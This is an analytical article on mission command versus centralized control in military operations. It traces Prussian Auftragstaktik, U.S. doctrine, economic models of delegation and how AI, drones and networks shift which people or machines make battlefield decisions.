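# Mission command and centralized control in AI-enabled military operations

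## Command by purpose and command by detailed instruction

Mission command is a style of command in which the superior states the result wanted and its purpose, and the subordinate decides how to achieve it. Under the opposite style, centralized control, a headquarters decides how, when and where subordinate units act. Every army uses some of both, and officers have argued about the right proportion since at least the middle of the nineteenth century. Artificial intelligence has reopened the argument because it strengthens both styles. Software can give a headquarters a nearly live view of its units and do enough of the staff work for it to direct each one. Software can also run drones and vehicles that pursue a commander's stated purpose without step-by-step direction.

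The choice between command by purpose and command by detailed instruction affects more than efficiency. Governments sometimes want to stop an attack that has already begun, because the politics have changed or the attack was based on a mistake. How readily a force stops depends partly on which people or machines in it are making the decisions.

### Command and control

Soldiers usually say "command and control" as one phrase, but the two words mean different things. *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's main manual on the subject, defines command as the lawful authority a commander has over subordinates by rank or appointment. Command also carries responsibility for what those subordinates do. Control means regulating forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intended. In practice, this involves collecting reports, comparing the actual situation with the one the commander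 wants, and sending out corrections.

Australian doctrine makes nearly the same distinction. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a study of how soldiers work with robots, quotes the doctrine's five elements of command: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. The doctrine defines control more narrowly, as authority over part of what subordinate organizations do when they implement orders.

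Under the American manual, command belongs only to a person, not to a headquarters, and commanders can delegate authority but never responsibility. A colonel who lets a captain choose the route is still responsible for that choice. So when an army moves detailed decisions up to a headquarters, down to a platoon or across to a computer, it rearranges control, but the commander remains responsible, at least in doctrine.

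From 2012 the U.S. Army used "mission command" for a philosophy, a category of staff activity and the system that supported it, so officers had different ideas of what their superiors expected. The 2019 doctrine revision, which Stenson and Crisco (2019) announced in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, brought back "command and control" as the general term and kept "mission command" for one approach to it.

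### One attack, two orders

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when their orders no longer fit. The U.S. Army asks commanders to write it themselves, keep it to a brief paragraph, and make it clear enough that soldiers two levels down will remember it. A mission order emphasizes the result and leaves the method to the recipient. It has the same five paragraphs as any other Army order (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal) but differs in how the commander fills them in.

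Suppose that a battalion of 600 soldiers has to cross a bridge at six in the morning, and that enemy infantry on a nearby hill can fire on it. The battalion commander gives the hill to a company of about 120 under a captain. Written as a mission order, with the supply and radio paragraphs left out, the task might read:

> About thirty enemy infantry with two machine guns hold Hill 210, in range of the bridge. The battalion crosses the bridge from 0600. Your company seizes Hill 210 by 0530 so that the enemy cannot fire on the bridge during the crossing. My intent is a safe crossing. When the last vehicle is over, I want no enemy within sight of the bridge and your company ready to hold off a counterattack until noon. Company C is attacking west of the mill road, so stay east of it. The mortars fire at your request.

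The same attack as a detailed order:

> About thirty enemy infantry with two machine guns hold Hill 210. Leave the orchard at 0430 in column, 1st Platoon leading, and follow the streambed to the stone wall. At 0505, 1st Platoon opens fire from the wall on the machine guns. Mortars fire on the summit from 0505 to 0515. At 0515, 2nd Platoon assaults up the east slope. 3rd Platoon stays in the orchard until battalion calls it forward. Report on reaching the wall and the summit. Nobody goes past the summit without permission from battalion.

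Under the first order, the battalion commander sets the task, the deadline, the reason and a boundary. The captain chooses the route, the departure time, the formation, which platoon assaults and when the mortars fire. Under the second order, the captain can decide little beyond how fast the column walks and where each squad lies behind the wall.

Suppose a scout reports at five o'clock that the hill is empty and that the machine guns have moved to a farmhouse half a mile north, still in sight of the bridge. The first captain's task, read literally, no longer serves its purpose, but the captain knows the purpose, so the company attacks the farmhouse and reports the change when it can. This is disciplined initiative, which is action a subordinate takes without orders but within the commander's intent and stated limits. The second captain follows every line of the order and takes the empty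 hill on time, and the battalion drives onto a bridge under fire. The U.S. Army expects subordinates to improvise even in a tightly controlled operation once their orders stop making sense. But the second order never mentions the bridge, so the captain does not know what a new plan should accomplish.

The detailed order does make the battalion easier to coordinate. At 0512 the battalion commander knows where every platoon is, and the mortar crews can fire on the summit without first asking whether their own side has reached it. The first captain has to warn the mortars and perhaps Company C before turning north. Shigeo Kikuchi's *Mission Command in Networked Forces* (2024), a study of American doctrine from Japan's defense research institute, draws on the historian Martin van Creveld to describe the general tradeoff. Centralizing reduces uncertainty for the senior commander but leaves more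 of it for the lower ranks, while delegating works only if headquarters accepts knowing less.

Scripted execution means carrying out a plan step by step as written, with little local power to depart from it. The term helps with a weakness in NATO's definition of mission command, which pairs centralized intent with "decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that execution is decentralized in any army, including the Russian one, because somebody at the front always has to carry out the orders. "Decentralised execution" therefore means nothing unless decisions about method are delegated along with the work.

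### The Prussian tradition and its revival

Mission command descends from Auftragstaktik, the Prussian and German tradition of command by mission. The U.S. Army traces it to the reforms after Napoleon beat Prussia at Jena in 1806. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, a history from the Australian Army Research Centre that draws on the German scholar Stephan Leistenschneider, gives those reforms only an indirect role and starts the story in 1858. That December, Prince William, the new regent, ordered his generals to oppose premature intervention by superiors, which he believed spoiled officers' love of the service and kept them from learning independence. The order later became known as the "Magna Charta of Independence".

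Prince Friedrich Karl, who commanded an army corps, took up command by purpose with enthusiasm. He liked to tell of a staff officer who was rebuked for calmly carrying out an order. The king, the officer was told, had given him his rank so that he would know when to disobey. Technology also encouraged this approach, because breech-loading rifles inflicted too many casualties on packed columns. Infantry spread out, and the leaders on the spot had to make more of the decisions.

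Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, applied the idea to senior commanders. He held that no plan extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. In his *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* of 1869, quoted in a Small Wars Journal article, he wrote, "The higher the authority, the shorter and more general will the orders be." Each level below adds the precision it needs and keeps its freedom of decision. Moltke also thought that a commander who keeps intervening ruins the effectiveness of the people whose work he takes over and takes on more tasks than he can perform.

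Prussian junior officers showed a great deal of initiative in the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870–71, and sometimes made up for their superiors' mistakes, but the army disagreed about the lesson. A group known as the "normal-tacticians", including the generals Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski, wanted binding, uniform procedures because they doubted that a modern infantry attack would hold together if each leader directed his own part. The regulations of 1888 rejected their position. The word Auftragstaktik did not appear in print until the 1890s, and according to a second article in Small Wars Journal it began as a term of abuse. The theoretical debate ended around 1906, after German officers had studied the Boer and Russo-Japanese wars.

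Later admirers have played down much of this. *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, an article in The Strategy Bridge, describes Auftragstaktik as widely regarded as the best command philosophy in military history. Donald Vandergriff, whose book the Modern War Institute reviewed in *Can Mission Command Actually Work*, wants the U.S. Army to adopt it outright. Historians of the German army are more careful. Antulio Echevarria complains that writers in military journals have greatly abused the term, and Marco Sigg speaks of "interpretation anarchy".

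Sigg's 2014 study is the most damaging to the legend because it examines behavior as well as regulations, from the wars of unification to 1945. Sigg found comparatively little Auftragstaktik at the lower tactical levels, where the legend places it, but plenty among higher commanders, who used it to go well beyond their orders. In the Second World War, some senior officers pursued their own plans on the pretext that they had orders "to destroy the enemy". In the three divisions Sigg examined closely, better communications and leading from the front seem to have reduced delegation at the lower levels. Between the wars, German officers had already asked whether radio removed the problem that Auftragstaktik existed to solve, and AI now raises a similar question.

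The U.S. Army's own manual includes a counterexample from May 1940. German columns were moving through the Ardennes forest on a strict timetable, and they fell into disorder when junior leaders began making their own decisions about movement. Their commander, Ewald von Kleist, threatened offenders with the death penalty. Days later, at the Meuse river, the same army expected continuous initiative from everyone. The record therefore shows that officers disputed the norm of delegation and applied it unevenly, not that delegation won Germany's battles. Andrew Hill and Heath Niemi, whom War on the Rocks quotes in *When the world's at stake*, conclude that mission command is one possible answer to the question of control and sometimes the wrong one.

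American officers had practiced parts of mission command without the German word. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman that he would set out the work he wanted done and leave Sherman free to do it in his own way, though he asked to see the plan. The Army's 1905 field regulations warned against orders that trespass on "the province of the subordinate". The deliberate revival came in the 1980s, when the Army built mission command into AirLand Battle, its 1982 doctrine for fast-changing battles, and the Marine Corps, reforming itself after Vietnam, adopted it as part of maneuver warfare. According to Kikuchi, the Navy and the Air Force followed after 2010. Both had centralized heavily as networks improved, and they now expected China or Russia to attack those networks in a war. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force doctrine realigns to create a more lethal resilient force* sums up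 the service's version as centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution.

NATO has made mission command its overall philosophy of command, and Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also say they follow it. Hepworth and colleagues cite research that finds considerable differences in how Western militaries practice it.

### The principles in current U.S. doctrine

The U.S. Army lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

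The first three must exist before anyone writes an order. Competence comes from training, and commanders decide how much to delegate based on how competent they think their subordinates are. Commanders and subordinates must also trust each other. A captain will not attack the farmhouse if the colonel has a record of punishing honest mistakes, and the Army concedes that there are few shortcuts to building trust. Shared understanding starts with common schooling and a common professional language, and it decays unless people keep talking. It requires agreement on the outcome but not on the method.

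Intent and mission orders turn that groundwork into instructions. The intent gives a purpose and also sets the limits of initiative. The captain may leave the hill for the farmhouse, but the order does not authorize chasing the enemy into the next valley.

Under disciplined initiative, subordinates have a duty to act when orders no longer apply or when an opportunity or threat appears. They should consider whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the larger operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. They consult first if time allows, but when in doubt they act, provided they stay within the intent. The Army also wants them, as far as possible, to report what they are about to do and then do it unless the commander refuses. A rule under which subordinates act as they judge best unless the superior forbids it is called command by negation.

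Under mission command, commanders accept the risk that some of their subordinates' decisions will go wrong, but they avoid gambling, which the Army defines as risking the force without reasonable information about the outcome.

In Army doctrine, the degree of control depends on the operation. The manual recommends tighter control when many units must act within a short time, such as in an air assault or a river crossing, and looser control in a pursuit.

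The 2019 edition still appears to be current. An unofficial draft list of Army manuals from the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team (2026), a group in the Army's European and African command, still gave its date as 31 July 2019 in March 2026. The surrounding doctrine has changed, however. The manual ties mission command to "unified land operations", but the Army's operational concept is now multidomain operations, according to *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026), a Military Times article on the Army's October 2026 guidance, *How the Army Fights*. In May the Army published a doctrine note, presented by DVIDS in *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes* (2026), on replacing the single large command post with a network of small, dispersed ones, because sensors and long-range weapons have made large headquarters too easy to find and hit.

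### Where AI enters

AI can be part of a headquarters' picture of the battlefield, its staff work, and the units that carry out its orders. A fictional scene in War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) includes all three. In 2028 an infantry company commander in the Indo-Pacific reads live data from small drones, satellites and terrain models. Algorithms analyze terrain, readiness, doctrine and past cases to propose places to engage the enemy. The platoons include autonomous ground vehicles that carry sensors, mortars and attack drones.

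The first step is to build a picture of the battlefield. Sensors now produce more data than people can read, and software can filter it, flag what is unusual and merge the rest into one map. *How the Army Fights* calls for AI to do this and to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it, according to The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026). Such a map does not by itself favor either style of command, because a general can use it to direct platoons and a platoon leader can use it to act with less direction from the general.

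Staff work covers estimating, comparing options and drafting orders. Software does these tasks faster than officers can, so it can quickly produce and revise the timetable in the detailed order above, which would take a human staff an hour or two. Under time pressure, though, people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendation without checking it.

The relevant software within units is the AI agent, which is built on an AI model and pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and choosing its own actions. An agent that flies an armed drone may also be an autonomous weapon, which the U.S. Department of Defense defines as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Hepworth and colleagues describe machines as shifting from tools to teammates. For several principles of mission command, they answer "Yes and No" to whether a machine can meet them.

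Two questions therefore sort the possibilities. Does the headquarters or the unit make the detailed decisions, and do people or machines make them?

| Arrangement | Who makes the detailed decisions | The attack on Hill 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Central human | Officers at headquarters | The battalion staff writes the timetable and corrects it by radio |
| Delegated human | Leaders in the unit | The captain chooses the route, the time and the assault |
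| Central AI | Software at headquarters | A planning system sets times and routes for each platoon, drone and mortar, and revises them as reports arrive |
| Delegated AI | Software in the unit | Drones receive the purpose and the limits, and choose their own approach and moment to strike |

All four arrangements are forms of control, and in each a human commander can set the purpose and bear the responsibility, although the commander's influence over events may differ a great deal. Real forces mix them, and a single operation can move from one to another. In an air assault, for example, headquarters may time the landing to the minute, and the troops then decide for themselves how to fight on the ground.

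Any of the four can carry out a preset offensive, an attack whose targets, sequence and timing the planners fixed before launch. The battalion's crossing is a very small example. A large one might combine missile strikes, air raids and a ground advance, each timed to the effects of the one before. If a ceasefire takes hold at 0510 and the division sends a halt order, an instruction for forces already attacking to stop, the order must reach the person or machine choosing the next step while there is still a step to cancel. A battalion staff or a planning system can cancel the whole timetable at once, provided that the link to the platoons works and someone at headquarters intervenes. A captain out of radio contact cannot hear the order, but might see the enemy laying down arms and work out that the attack no longer serves its purpose. What a drone out of contact would do depends on how well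 it interpreted its instructions.

The U.S. Army considers the ability of units to keep operating when communications fail a strength of mission command. But that ability also lets them keep fighting after headquarters wants them to stop. A force that relies on detailed instructions may be hard to stop too, because it may carry out its existing orders to the end if no new ones arrive. It is not obvious from the definitions which of the four arrangements makes a preset offensive hardest to stop.

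## When delegating decisions pays

*Command in War* (1985), by Martin van Creveld, describes a tradeoff in which either headquarters or the lower ranks must live with more uncertainty. The naval theorist Milan Vego adds that when subordinates need less initiative, their orders need more detail and they need to know less about the commander's intent.

To decide who should make a particular decision, a commander has to go beyond van Creveld's tradeoff and compare how much damage ignorance does at each level. Economists who study firms have tried to make that comparison exact.

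### Information, aims and coordination

A superior who does not delegate a decision has to rely on what subordinates report. A captain who wants more mortar fire than the colonel would give has a reason to overstate the enemy's numbers. The colonel expects this and discounts the report, so some of what the captain saw never affects the decision. If the colonel lets the captain decide, the captain can use everything he or she knows, but will decide according to his or her own wishes, which differ a little from the colonel's.

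The economist Wouter Dessein analyzed this choice in 2002. As the economists Foerster and Habermacher summarize his result, decision-makers often delegate to avoid losing information, but may keep authority and accept poor reports when the specialist's objectives differ considerably from their own. So a superior should delegate when the subordinate's departure from the superior's aim would do less harm than the superior's poorer information.

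Headquarters also has to make units fit together. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, modeled a company with two divisions. Each division has a decision to make, d₁ or d₂, and only its own manager can see the local conditions, θ₁ or θ₂. Division 1 loses

(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

The left-hand term is the loss from a decision that fits local conditions badly, and the right-hand term is the loss from poor coordination between the two divisions, weighted by δ. Each manager gives a weight λ to the results of their own division and 1 − λ to those of the other, with λ between 1/2 (impartial) and 1 (wholly selfish). Headquarters cares about both divisions equally but cannot see either one's local conditions, so it relies on reports it cannot verify.

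Alonso and colleagues found that decentralization performs better than centralization, however much coordination matters, if managers are not very biased toward their own divisions. When coordination becomes more important, managers know that headquarters will impose a compromise, so they exaggerate their local needs and headquarters learns less. Managers who talk directly to each other become more honest, because each wants to avoid a clash. The result holds when λ, the weight managers put on their own division, is below 17/28. At that threshold, they care roughly one and a half times as much about their own division as about the other one. Centralization performs better only when the bias and the need for coordination are both large.

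Two neighboring company commanders have much the same problem, and the result gives some support to the Army's emphasis on trust and shared purpose. But the headquarters in the model cannot observe the enemy directly. A brigade with drones overhead does not have to ask a captain how many enemy soldiers are on the hill, so the captain's reasons to exaggerate matter less and the case for delegating is weaker.

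### A worked example

In this invented example, which is much simpler than a real battle, an enemy column is moving through a forest. A brigade commander wants a drone company to keep its patrol directly above the vehicles carrying bridging equipment. The column's position drifts at random, and the variance of that drift (the column's average squared distance from its starting point) grows by s² every hour.

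Suppose headquarters directs the patrol using information that is D hours old, where D includes the time for a report to go up, the staff to decide, and the order to come back. Headquarters' best guess of the column's position is its last known position, and the mean squared error of that guess is s²D.

The leader of the drone company sees where the column is now, but may have misunderstood which vehicles the brigade commander cares about. Let b be the distance between the place the leader chooses and the place the commander would have wanted. Let c be the cost of poor coordination, such as two companies watching the same vehicles, in the same units of squared kilometers. Delegation wins when

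b² + c < s²D

If s² is 1 km² per hour and c is zero, a picture four hours old gives headquarters an average squared error of 4 km², so delegation is better as long as the company leader is off by less than 2 km. If the picture is 15 minutes old, that limit falls to 0.5 km. The table adds other delays and a case in which poor coordination carries a penalty.

| Age of headquarters' picture (D) | Tolerable error about intent, c = 0 | Tolerable error about intent, c = 0.5 km² |
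|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 3.5 km | 3.4 km |
| 4 hours | 2 km | 1.9 km |
| 1 hour | 1 km | 0.7 km |
| 15 minutes | 0.5 km | None: headquarters does better even if the leader understands the intent perfectly |

Coordination costs hardly affect whether to delegate when headquarters has almost no information, but even a small coordination cost can determine the choice when its information is almost live.

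Jamming lengthens the delay D. A company with b = 1 km and c = 0.5 km² should take direction from headquarters while the delay is under an hour and a half, and decide for itself after that. But jamming can also stop neighboring companies from talking to each other, which raises c. If c rises to 2 km², the break-even delay doubles to three hours, so jamming favors delegation less when it also cuts those links. If the links to headquarters fail completely, a unit that does not decide for itself is left with its last orders. A patrol following a plan that the staff fixed nine hours earlier will typically be 3 km from the column.

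Faster networks and faster analysis lower D. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites public reports that the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting platform that the U.S. Army uses, cut the time needed to process satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute. If image processing were the only delay, the tolerable error in the example would fall from 3.5 km to about 130 meters. People still have to decide and send the order, so the real change is smaller. The same networks can also connect the companies with each other, which lowers c and helps delegation.

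Better AI agents lower b if they interpret a commander's purpose more accurately. When c is zero, halving an agent's error from 1 km to 0.5 km cuts the break-even delay from an hour to 15 minutes. However, copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas the mistakes of several human leaders would partly cancel out. AI that does staff work also lowers D, so whether progress in AI favors delegation depends on which improves faster, the agents or the staff software.

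Because the formula uses averages, it gives little weight to rare errors with terrible consequences.

### Evidence from factories

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano proposed a different model of who decides. In it, workers face both common and rare problems. They can learn to solve a problem themselves, which takes effort, or ask a manager, which takes up the manager's time. It is efficient for workers to learn the common problems and pass the rare ones up. A worker should keep learning until the effort of mastering one more problem equals the chance that it will come up multiplied by the effort of getting help with it.

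Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and takes the ones they can't solve to a manager, who spends half an hour on each. If workers can solve 80 percent of their problems, one manager can support ten workers. If they can solve 90 percent, one manager can support twenty.

Information technology and communication technology have opposite effects on who makes decisions. When information is easier to find, workers learn to handle more problems and have more autonomy, whereas easier communication leads them to learn less and ask more, so decisions move up. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could make decisions about war and peace because asking the government at home took too long, but faster communication ended that. Nurses, on the other hand, can now diagnose many complaints that used to require a doctor, because they have the information they need.

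Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) tested this on manufacturers in the United States and Europe in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at firms with 50 to 5,000 employees, and 45 percent of the firms they approached took part. The study uses about 1,000 firms in eight countries for which separate software data existed.

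The interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and allocated tasks. Workers mostly controlled the pace in only 11 percent of cases.

Bloom and colleagues then compared these answers with the technology each firm had. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning, software that combines a company's data on orders, stocks, machine failures and finance. Workers had more autonomy where they had computer-aided design and manufacturing tools, and their managers supervised more people. Both workers and plant managers had less autonomy in firms with intranets, which make it easier to ask headquarters.

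Firms that delegate a lot might buy different software, so the economists also used two influences on technology adoption that had nothing to do with delegation. The first was a plant's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the market leader in enterprise resource planning, started. Firms nearer the town were more likely to have the software. The second was the difference in telecommunications prices caused by national regulation. The results were stronger with these measures.

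The two kinds of technology moved decisions in opposite directions, which also counts against two rival explanations. Both should have moved decisions down if technology mattered because it made coordination easier, and up if it mattered because it let bosses see what subordinates were doing.

It is debatable how far this applies to armies. Firms and armies are both hierarchies that handle routine problems at low levels and send exceptions up, and the average firm in the study, with 250 people, is about the size of two infantry companies. But a factory's problems recur, which makes it worthwhile for workers to learn the common ones, while an enemy tries to create unfamiliar problems. An enemy may also jam military networks or feed them false data, which factories seldom have to deal with. And the survey measured standing authority over slow decisions such as hiring, not authority to change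 a plan in the next ten minutes. The study is good evidence that different technologies push decisions in different directions, but weak evidence of how large the effect would be in combat.

Software that tells a platoon leader what is on the other side of a hill is information technology in Garicano's sense, while software that sends the platoon's view to a general is communication technology. Many military AI systems do both. Matei and Reed would like AI to condense the data going up and return only short, relevant guidance to the front, which they believe would strengthen mission command. They also warn that this visibility may tempt senior leaders to micromanage tactical decisions. Garicano's model gives a reason to take the warning seriously, because when technology such as live video makes it easier for headquarters to answer a question, there is less reason to equip the platoon to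 answer it.

### Ships and aircraft

The U.S. Navy and Air Force offer a rough test of these ideas in armed forces, because both moved from tight central control to an official preference for mission command within a few years.

According to Kikuchi, the Air Force has been the most centralized of the services. One explanation at the time for the American defeat at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in 1943 was that ground commanders had each controlled their own share of the aircraft. After the Gulf War of 1991, the principle of a single air commander for a whole theater prevailed. That commander works through an air operations center, which issues an air tasking order that assigns sorties to targets in detail. In 2009 Clint Hinote wrote that better technology since the 1990s had made it easy for the theater commander to direct individual aircraft, and that this had happened during the 1995 bombing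 campaign in Bosnia. Easier communication had moved decisions up the chain of command, as Garicano's model would suggest.

Officers then began to expect communications links to fail. An air operations center is a fixed building, and in 2014 David Deptula, a retired general, called it an "extremely lucrative target" for long-range missiles. The same year General Michael Hostage, who ran Air Combat Command, argued that the old system had worked in Iraq and Afghanistan only because nobody there had interfered with American communications. He proposed letting lower-level centers and airborne command aircraft take over when contact with the main center failed. The Air Force put this into its basic doctrine in 2021. By then it also planned to fly from many small, scattered bases, which are harder to hit but harder to direct from one place.

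Although the Navy had an older tradition of command by negation, Kit de Angelis and Jason Garfield complained in 2016 that a Cold War system designed for it had become a means of micromanagement, with higher staffs sending "rudder and engine orders" to ships over chat. Navy doctrine named mission command as the preferred approach in April 2020. It cited enemy attacks on the network and also the possibility that a fleet may choose to go silent, because radio transmissions reveal a ship's position.

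In terms of the worked example, both services expected D to rise, but neither could make c small. Robert Rubel argued in 2018 that an enemy fleet's defenses can probably withstand a single ship's missiles, so an effective attack has to combine missiles from several ships and different directions. A captain who fires at a good moment for one ship may waste missiles that the whole fleet needed. Dmitry Filipoff concluded that higher commanders, rather than individual ship captains, should hold the authority to fire anti-ship missiles.

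Distance also weakens the usual argument that the person at the front knows best. When the target is beyond the horizon, a captain depends on someone else's sensors, and Rubel points out that a distant operations center may have the better picture, although the opposite can also happen. The formula can take this into account. If the subordinate's own picture is d hours old, delegation wins when

b² + c < s²(D − d)

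If the ship's information is older than headquarters', the right-hand side is negative, so delegation is the worse choice even if the captain understands the intent perfectly and no coordination is needed.

The Air Force has a similar difficulty. Gene Kamena of the Air War College criticized the air tasking order for giving too little guidance for when the situation changes. But fighters need tankers and radar aircraft to be in the right place at the right time, and a tanker crew cannot work out from a statement of intent when to arrive. Frederick Coleman argues that a wing commander at a scattered base will not have enough aircraft to mount an effective strike, so somebody still has to plan across the whole force.

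Coleman proposes moving planning out of one building and into cloud software that many centers share. He thinks a complete loss of communications is very unlikely, and cites Ukraine's experience. During a short interruption, units would follow the latest version of the plan. Tom Clarity suggests a looser approach for the Navy. Dispersed ships would wait until they have a target and a brief connection. The ship closest to the target would then choose the direction and time of the attack, and the others would join in or cover the attackers.

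The history of the two services fits the theory reasonably well. Control moved up the chain of command when communication became easy, moved down when officers expected to lose communication, and stayed near the top for the tasks that were hardest to coordinate. But this is a weak test, because the evidence is mostly doctrine and articles by officers, and neither service has since fought an enemy able to cut its links on a large scale. The Navy's experience with command by negation also shows that practice can differ a great deal from written doctrine.

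### Hill and Niemi's objection

In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017) criticize the U.S. Army for assuming that commanders should delegate as much as possible and for not teaching them how to decide where control should lie.

They argue first from history that technology has sometimes favored delegation and sometimes tighter control. The Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple worked because their soldiers did not make independent decisions. Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus brought infantry under tighter control to mass musket fire, often with decisive success.

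They also doubt that speed matters as much as advocates of mission command claim. They note that George Custer exercised mission command at the Little Bighorn and lost, and that Fabius Maximus saved Rome from Hannibal by refusing to fight on Hannibal's timetable.

Their main argument depends on a distinction between awareness, or knowing what is happening, and understanding, or knowing why it is happening and what to do about it. Sensors and networks are making awareness easy to get at every level. Understanding remains rare, and the person closest to the enemy does not always have it. So the decision should go to whoever understands the situation best and can act on it in time, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. Apollo 13's crew needed engineers on the ground to work out how to build an air filter. In Normandy, though, a soldier thought of fitting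 metal teeth to the front of tanks to break through hedgerows, and General Omar Bradley's army adopted the idea.

Hill and Niemi propose that commanders ask how fast decisions have to be, how complex the problems are, how difficult communication is, and what the political consequences of failure would be. Strategic risk, difficult problems and few operations are reasons to centralize control, while rapid change, poor communications and many simultaneous operations are reasons to delegate it. Most of this fits the formula, in which a fast-changing situation raises s² and poor communications raise D.

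The closest thing to a reply is Anthony King's "Mission Command 2.0", though it appeared a few months earlier. King argued that under twentieth-century mission command each subordinate acted alone on the superior's intent, whereas commanders at the same level now have to coordinate with one another. He argued that they can do so without waiting for orders if they share definitions and an understanding of the situation. Clarity's ships are an example. If King is right, a need for coordination is not by itself a reason to centralize, which is also what Alonso and colleagues found for managers whose bias is small.

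Hill and Niemi would probably answer that shared understanding is easy when the rules are simple but hard when a situation is ambiguous, and that delegation makes units diverge in ambiguous situations. That seems right to the extent that units cannot communicate. King's proposal is strongest where they have at least intermittent contact. The Army's position has also become harder to criticize, since its 2019 manual allows the degree of control to vary with the operation.

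Hill and Niemi also expect the first fully automated units to be tactical ones, in which many robots act together at a speed no human can match. A lieutenant who tried to intervene would be too slow and would disrupt the robots' coordination, so meaningful control would move to higher levels. This is plausible for the humans involved, but the software in the field would make the detailed decisions, such as which robot goes where. Headquarters would set the purpose and leave the method to the machines. This arrangement is delegated AI, and it could remove the lieutenant from the decision without giving the general more say over the details.

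Their question about political consequences is the one the formula handles worst, partly because it assumes that the superior's aim stays the same. Suppose that the aim also drifts, with a variance of q² per hour, and that the unit's knowledge of the aim is as old as headquarters' knowledge of the battlefield. Delegation then wins only when

b² + c < (s² − q²)D

In most battles the enemy's position changes much faster than the commander's purpose, so q² is small and the earlier result barely changes. But a ceasefire changes the purpose all at once. A captain who can see everything on the hill may then not know that the attack should stop, and the longer the communications delay, the longer the attack continues.

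## How networks draw decisions up to senior commanders

More current information can justify a headquarters in taking over a unit's decision, but generals also do it because they can see the fight, will answer for the result, or miss commanding in the field. In *Tactical Generals*, the defense analyst P. W. Singer (2009) described how live video and global networks encourage this. Singer calls a senior officer who uses these tools to make decisions that belong to junior leaders a "tactical general."

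Singer argued that networks were drawing generals into the work of corporals. Many of the people around Donald Rumsfeld, the former defense secretary, had expected that linking every soldier to one network would instead give lower units more initiative. Analysts at the time were also discussing the "strategic corporal", General Charles Krulak's term for a junior soldier whose actions can affect a whole war. The same technology let a 20-year-old corporal call in air strikes that a 40-year-old colonel had once directed.

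### Singer's argument

Singer opens with a four-star general who proudly described spending two hours at his headquarters watching video from a Predator drone. The general saw two insurgent leaders slip into a compound, then watched armed men come and go until he was sure the compound was a legitimate target and any civilians inside must know what it was used for. He ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb.

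The general wanted the strike to go exactly as he intended because he would have to answer for any civilian deaths. U.S. doctrine gives him some support, since commanders who can never delegate responsibility have a motive to keep the decision too. Singer concedes that nobody knows the commander's intent better than the commander, that subordinates have lost battles by misreading it, and that a general who is watching can change a plan when events make it outdated.

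But when generals make such decisions, junior officers learn to wait for them. Four of the people Singer interviewed called this the "Mother, may I?" syndrome. An Air Force officer in the Middle East recalled that information that could have saved lives sat in someone's email queue for six hours. The network could have delivered an answer within seconds, but the message had to wait for a person. That wait adds to the delay D in the worked example, so a faster network can make D longer if it leads everyone to send their questions to the same officer.

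Meanwhile the general neglects the strategic and policy questions that are his job, and the captains and majors he has bypassed cannot take them over. Singer compares these generals to players who don't want to miss the Super Bowl. The generals have prepared for battle all their lives, and many remember their years in the field as the best of their careers.

Finally, intervention by generals deprives future commanders of practice in making decisions. A former Predator squadron commander told Singer that a general's intervention might save the day the first time, but he worried that the lieutenant would conclude that the people in the rear are smarter and later become a colonel or a general with no experience of making decisions. This can reinforce itself, because a general whose officers have had little practice has a sound reason to keep control.

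### What the generals saw

Live video can also mislead the people watching it. In Operation Anaconda, a 2002 battle against Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters in Afghanistan's Shah-i-Khot valley, American commanders watching live video saw al-Qaeda fighters cross a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there. Major Louis Bello, who coordinated the division's fire support in the battle, said that such video seduced commanders into neglecting whatever the drone was not filming, which was often more important.

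A digital map caused a similar mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. General Tommy Franks, the overall commander, followed the war on Blue Force Tracker, a large electronic display of American units and the Iraqi units facing them. At one point it showed no Iraqis near several units of the Army's V Corps, so Franks concluded that the American units were idle and berated the commander of his land forces. Those units were actually in one of the hardest battles of the invasion, against Saddam Fedayeen, irregular fighters whose groups were too small to have their own symbols on the map.

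Roger McDermott, a specialist on the Russian military, makes the same point about Ukraine in the Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*. An icon can show where a company is, but not whether its leader has slept in the past two days or whether two of its platoons have lost their best sergeants.

Networks also let several senior officers intervene at once. During Anaconda, drones sent video to bases and offices around the world. Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded the American ground forces, recalled that staffs from Tampa to the Pentagon called his own staff with questions and suggestions. Some callers wanted details for their generals' morning briefings. On another operation in Afghanistan, a Marine officer received orders from three senior commanders. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize only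 the road outside it, and the third only to patrol within five miles of his base. The officer, a veteran of the 1991 Gulf War, felt confident enough to risk his career and took the town.

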